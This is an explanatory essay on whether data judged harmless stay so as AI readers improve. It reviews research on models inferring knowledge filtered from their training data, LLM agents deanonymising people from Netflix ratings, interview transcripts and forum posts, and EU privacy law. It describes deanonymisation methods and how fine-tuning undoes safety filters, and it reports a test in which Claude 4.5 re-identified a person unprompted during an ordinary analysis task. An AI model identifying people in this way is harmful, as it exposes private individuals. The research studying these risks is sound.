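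Results can also differ between tasks. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment with 5 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with rewrites on mathematics and code at every budget. On general question answering, it did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six passes.

Question-answering tests are closer to what we want to know. In the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, the best ensemble (an average of models) scored about 9 percentage points higher than the best model trained in the usual way. But these were easy questions about science and everyday situations, and many web pages contain the knowledge needed to answer them, while a dangerous or private inference may depend on a few facts that appear only once or twice.

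## Can a model work out knowledge that was removed from its training data?

Developers who don't want a language model to learn something dangerous can remove the texts about it before training. This filters the data by topic, unlike the Common Crawl filters, which sorted pages by quality. The remaining texts may still contain evidence about what was removed, and a more capable model may be able to piece it together.

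Suppose the enemy's censors delete every newspaper article that mentions the coming attack. The papers still report that shops have run out of charts for one stretch of coast, that the navy has called up pilots who know a certain estuary, and that a ferry company has cancelled its October sailings. None of these items names the harbour involved, but an analyst combining them may narrow eight harbours down to one. No analyst can do this if the remaining articles give no information about the harbour, even when combined with anything else the analyst knows. If they do give some, how much can be worked out from them depends on the analyst.

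A filtered model can also acquire the missing knowledge without inferring anything. The filter may have missed some texts, or somebody may supply the information later, through further training or in the prompt. Any of these can raise a test score just as inference can, so researchers have to design experiments that tell them apart.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring something from facts that are scattered across training documents and absent from the prompt. They fine-tuned OpenAI's models on documents that each contained one small piece of evidence.

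In one task, the label "City 50337" stood for Paris. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between this city and a known city at least 2,000 km away, with some noise added. One exact distance leaves a circle of possible places, a second usually leaves two points, and a third usually identifies the city. Identifying the city therefore requires combining information from several documents. GPT-3.5 trained on about 5,000 such documents for each of five cities, and none of the documents named the city behind a label. When asked which city a label stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. When asked to pick out the local food from dishes of neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

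The other four tasks followed the same plan:

| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to work out | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city the label stood for | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Individual flips of a biased coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but above chance |
| Functions | An input and output of an unknown function | The function, such as x + 14 | Wrote down most of the simple ones |
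| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no label | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but above chance |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The parity task is a larger version of the exclusive-or example. One sum of several hidden values gives no information about any single value, so the model had to combine sums from different documents. The coin task also required combining many observations, since it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models seldom gave any answer a high probability, but those trained on the more biased coin gave the higher figure more probability. From those probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained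 on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models. The researchers left out Functions because of the cost. On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples of the training documents, so its advantage on those three lay in what it could infer from the documents. Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, so the comparison only suggests that the ability grows with scale.

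The models also failed often. GPT-3.5 did poorly on functions that both multiply and add. When it had to combine two functions it had learned separately, it beat the baseline by only 6%. Earlier work had found a related weakness, the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a relationship stated in only one direction can't use it in the other.

### Recognising Paris is easier than inventing it

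GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris before it was trained on the distances, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. It would be harder for a model to produce a hazardous method that appears nowhere in its training data. The study's closest test of this used functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883. The model did well on these even though its earlier training data probably contained few examples of them, but such functions are much simpler to work out than a hazardous method.

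The training data were also unusually helpful. Each model saw thousands of short documents about the same few unknowns, whereas the clues to a censored fact might be a handful of sentences among trillions of tokens. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences in settings that matter for safety. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

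In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned the newer GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, using 300 questions and answers about each and no sample replies. One chatbot always replies in German, another answers every question with the wrong choice of "yes" or "no", and the third prefers words that begin with a vowel. The first two come from Berglund and colleagues' *Taken out of context* (2023), and the third is new. Imran and colleagues then filled the prompt with replies typical of one chatbot, as if the model had written them itself, and asked for its name.

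After seeing German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to give the German-speaking chatbot's name. It struggled with the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to name the right one. GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. The stronger model again did better, but only on one chatbot out of three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which increasingly many words began with vowels. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots came to use such words more than a copy that hadn't. So a description in earlier training data can make later examples more effective, even if the model can't reliably identify which description applies.

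### Models that stayed ignorant

The experiments so far show that models can make some inferences from scattered evidence, but nothing had been removed from those models' original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with and some without texts on biology that could be misused, and tested them with questions on related but harmless facts.

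Their filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist. The stronger version removes any document that contains enough of these words, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker version runs a classifier on some of these documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hazardous topics, they scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They were trained on about 550 billion tokens, including plenty of ordinary science, but at this size and with this training they hadn't reconstructed enough of the missing facts for the test to detect.

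A model can score well on a test without knowing the subject. In the original multiple-choice test, anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every item that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also trained models on documents full of deliberately false biology, and this often raised the scores. False statements shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. A similar rise in a larger model could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had worked out the removed knowledge.

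O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. That is strong compared with earlier defences, but the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and somebody with more time and hardware could continue it.

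*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) strengthened filtering by adding steps during training that push the model away from predicting medical text well. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, its 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model with filtering alone.

Neither approach stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling a model's internal processing of chosen topics, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

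O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can look the information up, people could too, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a model that summarises what it finds, but less reassuring for one that can also plan and carry out long technical tasks.

Their results also don't show what careful reasoning would achieve, because the models weren't trained to follow instructions and were tested on single questions. A model trained to reason in writing before it answers might infer more from the same filtered text.

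### A handicap of 7,000 to 1

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how filtering works as models grow. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

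Many documents contain only a little medical information. A news report about a war may mention an outbreak of disease in a single sentence, and a filter that removes whole documents must either discard the report or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. In the strictest version of their method, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model never learns to predict the original.

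They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, calculated as follows:

1. Train a model on filtered text and record its loss on medical papers.
2. Train a series of models on unfiltered text with different amounts of computing power, and plot their losses on the same papers.
3. Read off how much computing power an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model's loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's computing power by this figure.

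With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed more than 7,000 times as much training compute as an unfiltered model that predicted medical papers equally well. With document filtering, it needed about 30 times as much. Rathi and Radford trained each model on a number of tokens proportional to its parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the largest token-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters.

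The filtered models scored close to chance on medical entrance and licensing exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

The slowdown from filtering increased with model size. This appears to contradict the idea that a more capable reader can infer the missing medical knowledge, since we might then expect filtering to be less effective on larger models.

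### A widening gap and a rising score

A filter can become more effective as models grow even while the filtered models get better at the removed subject, because the slowdown is measured relative to unfiltered models. Suppose that, as models grow, the score of the unfiltered ones on a medical exam rises from 40 to 90 out of 100, and that of the filtered ones from 25 to 50. The gap has widened from 15 points to 40, so the filter has become more effective by this measure, but the filtered models' score has doubled. If 45 points were enough to do harm, only the larger filtered model would be dangerous.

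The danger of a filtered model depends on what it can do, not on how much better it would have been without the filter. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models' loss on medical text also fell with more computing power, but more slowly than that of unfiltered models. The ratio between two such losses can grow indefinitely while both keep falling.

This improvement may have causes other than inference. The token classifier was good but not perfect, so some medical text must have got through, and a better model learns more from a few examples. Radford had seen something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short phrases in some of its English training documents. A model can also predict medical papers better because it has learned more about English, statistics and how scientists write.

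### A chess model that had never seen a check

A chess experiment comes closer to separating inference from leaks. In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack at once. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict the next move in recorded games. They trained some of these models only on games in which no check occurs, so the training data contained no replies to check, not even ones that a filter had missed.

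They then showed the models positions from other games just after a check. The models' top-ranked legal reply was the one actually played in 65–68% of games, almost as often as for models that had trained on checks (68–71%).

Models that had never seen a check were worse at telling which replies were legal. In another test, the researchers paired positions so that each of two quiet moves was legal in one position and illegal in the other. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move in both positions. Models that had never seen a check preferred it in both for 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93–97% for models trained on checks. The larger model had inferred more about a rule that none of its training games had shown in action.

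For other models, Marosi and Antal left the checks in the text but removed some or all of the replies from the training signal. The models could still read those replies, but received no credit for predicting them. Let f be the share of replies that still counted. For models with the same prediction error on other positions, the odds of a legal reply roughly followed

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

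where odds(1) belongs to a model for which all the replies counted and odds(0) to one for which none did. Suppose the first model gives legal replies a probability of 90%, or odds of 9, and the second gives them 50%, or odds of 1. If a tenth of the replies count, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. The last term, 0.9, is the contribution from the rest of the training data, and in this made-up case it is half the total. The formula also worked for capital cities in a model with 7 billion parameters, but for several other skills it was accurate only after the researchers had fitted extra parameters.

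Their measurements show the same widening gap between a chess model that did not learn from replies to check and one that did. Early in training, the first model's odds of giving a legal reply to check were about 13% of the second's. Later, when both had become much better at chess, that figure had fallen to about 1.4%.

But progress on everything else also made the missing skill easier to learn. When the researchers let the replies count again, the most advanced chess models reached a set level with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed. Including the 50 preparatory steps that restored the training software's internal state raises the figure to 3–7.5%. To check whether the models were simply faster at learning anything, the researchers taught them an artificial rule of equal difficulty, in which the right answers were shuffled versions of the real ones. A new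 model learned both rules about equally fast, but the advanced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the artificial rule as for the real one. So their earlier training had prepared them for this particular skill.

A model can be close to acquiring a skill even when its score is almost zero. One model had learned to write molecules as strings of symbols, but got no training signal for the digit that marks where a ring of atoms closes. It gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04%, so a safety test would have found almost no ability. After two training steps with that signal restored, the probability was 36%.

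Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine. Larger filtered models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens, as a share of their original training tokens, to match unfiltered ones. As models improve, then, filtered ones can fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed topic and also become easier to teach that topic.

### Facts that can't be worked out

Chess is a favourable case for inference, because someone who knows how the pieces attack can work out which moves would leave the king in danger. Other knowledge can't be deduced this way. A method may depend on a number found by experiment that nothing else in the training data reflects. A filtered model can then propose values, but like an analyst with one-time-pad ciphertext, it needs new data to choose between them.

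This may partly explain why filtering works better for some purposes than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for removing precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for removing tendencies such as insulting people, which a model can show without special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

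Dangerous skills probably depend on both facts that a model could infer and facts that it couldn't. Removing a few essential facts that it couldn't infer might protect better than removing many that it could, provided that a developer can tell the two kinds apart and nobody supplies the missing facts later. A classifier trained to recognise a subject doesn't make this distinction. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove whatever contributes most to the unwanted ability, including texts that don't look medical.

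### How long would a factor of 7,000 last?

We can get a feeling for the size of the slowdown by asking how long it would take to grow out of it. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, multiplied by the gains from better training methods. If it grows by a factor g each year, it makes up a slowdown of s in

t = ln(s) / ln(g) years.

For g = 15 and s = 7,000, this is 8.85/2.71, or about 3.3 years. By then, a filtered model would predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does today.

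The rate of 15 comes from multiplying two estimates published in 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together these give a factor of 11 to 14, so 15 is slightly generous. The answer is not very sensitive to the exact rate:

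| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to make up a factor of 30 (document filtering) | Time to make up a factor of 7,000 (token filtering) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 15-fold | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |

The calculation assumes that the slowdown stays at 7,000 as the models grow. In the experiments it increased with scale, because the filtered models' loss fell more slowly, so 3.3 years is a minimum if that trend continues. If the exponent describing how fast the loss falls were half as large for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, a filtered model would need 7,000², or 49 million, times as much effective compute to catch up with today's unfiltered model. At 15-fold growth a year, that would take 6.5 years.

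None of this shows when a filtered model will become dangerous. The starting point is a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and matching the same-sized model trained on unfiltered data would only bring it to the level of a weak medical student. The level at which a real hazardous skill becomes dangerous could be far above or below that, and average loss on medical papers is a poor guide to whether a model can make a particular inference.

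The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Better methods might also help filtered models more than unfiltered ones. For instance, training a model to reason at length may help most with questions whose answers it hasn't memorised. In either case, a filtered model might catch up sooner than calculated.

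Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful even if a model could work out the removed knowledge. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer will probably need to reason about it in writing, which gives monitoring software much more to detect than a memorised reply would. This only helps while a company runs the model on its own computers, because people who can download the model can switch the monitoring off.

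### An experiment that would settle it

The 2026 survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the main question here as unanswered: whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that have passed a filter, how much such data it would take, and how the answer changes with scale. Some of the necessary work has begun. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measuring how much computing power it takes to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. But fine-tuning supplies the missing information, so a test of whether a model can work out that information for itself has to exclude fine-tuning.

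A better test would use a harmless subject and train models over a wide range of sizes on three versions of the same text:

| Training text | Explicit statements of the facts | Indirect evidence about them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered | No | Yes |
| Filtered, with the clues removed as well | No | No |

The researchers would have to know exactly where the facts and clues are, which is almost impossible with ordinary web pages. They could invent a subject, such as the geography and trade of an imaginary country, and scatter documents about it through real text. Only some of the facts should follow from the clues. After training, each model would answer questions without search tools, once immediately and once after long written reasoning. The researchers would also ask for the answer indirectly, since a model may be able to solve a problem without recognising the name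 that experts give it.

If scores on the deducible facts rise with model size after training on the filtered text, but stay at chance when the clues are removed too, larger models are inferring what the filter removed. If both sets of scores stay at chance, the filter worked for the model sizes tested. If both rise equally, the models are guessing from the wording of the questions, or the researchers overlooked some remaining evidence. The facts that don't follow from the clues provide a further check, because a model that gets those right must have another source for them.

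The test should also set a pass mark in advance, high enough to represent a usable skill, and record the smallest model that reaches it when trained on each version of the text. This would show whether a filtered model can reach the pass mark, which measuring its slowdown relative to an unfiltered model can't show.

A less tidy version of this test would use historical texts. Researchers could train models only on texts written before 1915, which report Mercury's anomaly but not Einstein's explanation of it, and see whether larger models come closer to general relativity. They would have to exclude modern introductions and footnotes. The complete theory is a very demanding target, but smaller discoveries from later years could serve as easier ones.

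## What has happened to personal data once judged anonymous?

Organisations that publish records about people usually remove the names first. As with filtered training data, this works only if readers can't use what is left to infer what was removed. Anonymised records are the best-documented case of data that were judged harmless until more capable readers showed otherwise, partly because researchers can often check whether a proposed name is correct.

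### Half a million subscribers without names

Netflix released film ratings by 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a public competition. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knows only a little about a subscriber can easily find that person's record. They used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, and those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences. Identifying the users took background knowledge, just as understanding "Attack Heron" took the codebook.

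Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether language models can do more with the same background knowledge. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random, took a few of one subscriber's ratings, and added errors to the star ratings and dates. AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 then had to pick that person's record out of the 1,000. The agents could run code but couldn't search the web.

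| Ratings known | 2008 method, two settings | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% and 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% and 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3% and 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Picking one record out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Eight ratings nearly always contain that much, so the old method already did nearly as well as any reader could. With two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the old method, apparently because it used weak clues, such as dates that almost matched, more consistently. Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method, and its results varied widely across three samples of subscribers.

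### Interviews with 1,250 professionals

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published transcripts of interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. An AI interviewer had questioned 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. The script for the general workforce included a statement that what participants shared would not be "personally attributed" to them.

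In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used language models with web search to study the scientists' transcripts. Of the 125 scientists, 24 appeared to mention published work, and the models proposed a match with the highest confidence rating for seven of these. Li compared the seven transcripts with the publications and accepted six matches, in which the methods, results, timelines and team composition agreed. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

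Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, recommending that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

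Anthropic says it never relied on the redaction to keep participants anonymous, though participants may have thought otherwise. Models that could make the matches already existed on the day of the release, so this case did not require years of progress in AI. Li expects the risk to grow. In the seventh case, the scientist's main project was probably still under review at a journal or conference. Once the paper appears, the same model may be able to match it to the transcript.

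Other researchers have since examined these interviews. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six matches among the scientists, but can't tell whether they are the same six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed past research. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4%. All these counts rest on the researchers' judgement, since nobody has published the participants' names.

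### Linking accounts by what people write

To measure success more reliably, Lermen and colleagues chose people whose publicly linked accounts let them check identities, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. In other experiments, they split one person's posts into two profiles and tested whether a system could match them.

They report recall and precision. Recall is the share of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. The system can decline to guess, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

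In the first experiment, an agent with web search tried to name 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. On Reddit, a similar agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people discussing careers in software. Many of those 36 had mentioned no employer or project that set them apart.

The larger experiments used fixed sets of candidates and no web search. At 99% precision, the results were:

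| Matching task | Candidates | Recall of a Netflix-style method | Recall with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' posts on a general film forum to their posts on specialised ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 Reddit users' older posts to their newer ones | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

The first comparison exaggerates the advantage of better matching. The older method needs structured data, so the researchers reduced each person to a list drawn from 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The language models could use much more of what people had written. The film comparison is fairer because both methods started from the same lists of films, ratings and dates, although the language model could also check its choice against fuller text. The improvement in that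 comparison was only from 0% to 2.8%.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Users who link their accounts publicly probably reveal more than others, and two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts.

### What reasoning, web search and lower cost contributed

The LinkedIn experiment shows the effect of reasoning because all the language-model methods chose from the same accounts. The simplest method picked the account whose summary was most similar to the LinkedIn profile. The others used language models to compare the most likely accounts and check the choice, with GPT-5.2 doing the final check at low or high reasoning effort.

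| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Extra effort made no difference to recall at 90% precision but raised it at 99%, so it seems to have mainly improved the model's ability to distinguish reliable guesses from doubtful ones. In the film experiment, high effort raised recall at 99% precision from 1.4% to 2.8%.

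Some of this success may come from memory, since the models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit posts in training. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain all of it, because more reasoning improved the results. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since reasoning may also help a model use what it remembers.

Wen and Li tested how often language models could identify interviewees with and without web search. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so they knew the right names. The five best of 15 set-ups all used web search and named the right person in 47–48% of interviews. Without search, three models still named the right person in 15–28% of interviews from what they had learned in training, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 2.8%.

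Search sometimes only confirmed a name the model had already guessed. In 22% of the interviews, Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, searched for the right name before any search result had shown it. In another 19%, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li removed search access, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people in the first group, but only 25% of those in the second.

Reasoning also improved the searches. GPT-5.6 Terra named 38.9% of people correctly with no reasoning and 48.1% with the highest reasoning effort, while the share of interviews in which its searches turned up the right name rose from 42.0% to 53.3%. Once the right name appeared in the results, models identified the person about 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the name.

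Lower cost removes the protection that people had because nobody would spend a day investigating them, though it doesn't increase the most that a record can reveal. Lermen and colleagues think their models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but for much less money. Their web agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, which at 67% recall is about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. They estimate that a person might need hours for the same work, though they didn't time anyone doing it.

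### Hidden from one reader, visible to another

A publisher can test redacted data against one attacker before release, but a different attacker may still recover what was hidden, as Xu and colleagues showed in an experiment on fairness. Suppose a bank wants to assess loan applicants without using their age. It can train a program to convert each application into a new set of numbers, Z, that hides the applicant's age, U, and keeps other useful information. During training, an attacker tries to predict U from Z, and the program learns to make this difficult by minimising I_V(Z→U), where V is the attacker's predictive family.

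Xu and colleagues did this with three datasets in which the hidden attribute was gender, age or a combination of the two. They used three families of attackers: one that compared each record with similar known records, and two neural networks of different depths. Each attacker usually recovered least from data prepared against its own family. In one case, a two-layer neural network recovered the attribute with a score of 0.857 from data prepared against the family that compares records. The score is the chance that the attacker ranks a random person with the attribute above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Neither of these two families is simply a larger version of the other, so an attacker can succeed without being more capable in every respect.

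Redaction software can fail in a similar way. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Software that masks the names of people, places and organisations cut the average success rate of 12 set-ups only from 75% to 62%, and Kimi K3 still identified 85% of the people. A combination of ordinary facts that the software leaves in the text, such as a job, a project and a period of years, can be as distinctive as a name.

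Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average success to 34%. Even then, some reasoning models classified the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. False details also make the interviews less useful to honest readers.

### Are low identification rates reassuring?

A publisher could reply that most attempts at identification fail. Wen and Li matched 43 of 1,250 interviewees, leaving more than 96% unidentified. Ko and colleagues examined 30 ChatGPT conversations and could confirm only one identity. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Alex Nyffenegger and others in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Success rates from experiments that select people with a large public presence don't apply to everyone else.

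This is a good reason not to treat all anonymised text as if it carried names. But an average is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people. In the film experiment, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. It doesn't help the 43 interviewees that the other 1,207 are safe. Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues.

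An attacker can also often tell which guesses to trust. For six of the set-ups with web search, Wen and Li found that keeping only high-confidence guesses raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

Another version of the defence is that most anonymous accounts have no match for an attacker to find, so false matches will swamp the true ones. If a share π of accounts has a match,

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F),

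where R is recall, M is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong match, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any match. As π falls, even a small F can ruin precision.

Lermen and colleagues report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. To achieve that, the system must wrongly match fewer than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. But they tested only about 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate must come from a confidence level at which the system matched none of them. A system that wrongly matches 3 in 5,000 could produce the same test result, and then only about 1.5% of its matches would be right. The defence therefore remains plausible for large-scale searches in which true matches are extremely rare, but it is much weaker when an attacker already knows that someone took part in a study.

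### The reader in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about people who are identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26, one of its explanatory paragraphs, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available when the data are processed, and technological developments. The legal test therefore already depends on the reader, and its result can change when identification that once took hours of expert work can be done for a few dollars.

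A reader may also identify someone without meaning to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small artificial tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person appearing in both. When the user asked only an ordinary analytical question, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 46 of 60 cases and GPT-5 in 8. Intent alone would therefore be an unsafe guide to which means of identification people are likely to use.

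In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. The EU's authority for failing banks had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the Court held that such pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic, lawful means of identifying anyone. But the organisation that collected the data must still inform people of the recipients, even if those recipients cannot identify them.

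In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this idea into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person. This second rule matters most when considering future readers, because it would let the present holder disregard a more capable recipient.

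In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the Commission's new definition of personal data went beyond the Court's ruling. They pointed out that, according to the Court, data can become personal when they reach a recipient with the means to identify someone. National Law Review disagrees, arguing that their reading neglects the rest of the Court's reasoning. Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026) reports that in the same month a leaked draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition.

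The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position keeps the current definition of personal data but adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. Under that article, the same data could be personal for the organisation that controls them but not for an independent recipient without the means to identify anyone. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb thinks this would still narrow the law's scope, because tracking IDs and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside it.

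None of this is law yet. When the Council agreed its text, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expects negotiations to continue into 2027. Even the Council's version would offer little protection to someone who publishes transcripts on the open web, where the recipients include anyone with a search-enabled language model.

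## How long does a judgement that data are harmless stay valid?

A publisher can test data only against readers that already exist. If better readers come later, a judgement that the data are harmless can become false although nobody has changed the data. The argument for this has four premises:

1. What data reveal can do harm only if some reader gets enough usable information from them about a dangerous question, such as who a patient is or how to make a virus spread more easily.
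2. How much a reader gets depends on its computing power, methods and background knowledge.
3. The best available readers improve over time.
4. Nobody can recall data once they are public.

A judgement that data are harmless therefore holds only for the readers the publisher considered, and it can lapse when other readers appear. It will lapse only if the data contain enough information about the question and some reader becomes able to extract it while the answer still matters.

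### A formula for the lapse date

We can write the lapse date in the notation of V-information. Let R(t) be the set of readers who can get hold of the data X at time t, each with a predictive family V and background knowledge K. Let θ be the amount of information about the dangerous question Y that is enough to do harm. Then the judgement lapses at

T = the earliest t at which I_V(X→Y|K) ≥ θ for some reader in R(t).

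Suppose the army that intercepted the order has enough ships to guard two of the eight harbours. It has to rule out the other six, which takes 2 bits, so θ is 2. If it got only 1 bit, four harbours would remain and it could guard half of them. That would still be a serious problem for the enemy, so the threshold is a simplification even here.

The formula is an illustration. Nobody can use it to calculate an actual date, because we don't know what rules or background knowledge future readers will have, or how many bits about a hazardous method are enough to make data harmful. V-information is an average, so data that expose 43 people out of 1,250 can still have a low score. If an archive uses one fixed encryption key, the formula gives a date that is far too early, because V already includes a program with the right key built in.

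But the formula does show that a judgement can lapse without any progress in computing. Suppose one agency publishes X from the exclusive-or example and another later publishes K. Each agency can correctly judge that its own file reveals nothing by itself, but the first agency's judgement that X is harmless lapses once K is published. Similarly, background knowledge on other people's websites made Netflix's ratings revealing.

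In some cases the judgement never lapses, because one of the premises fails:

| Case | What fails |
|---|---|
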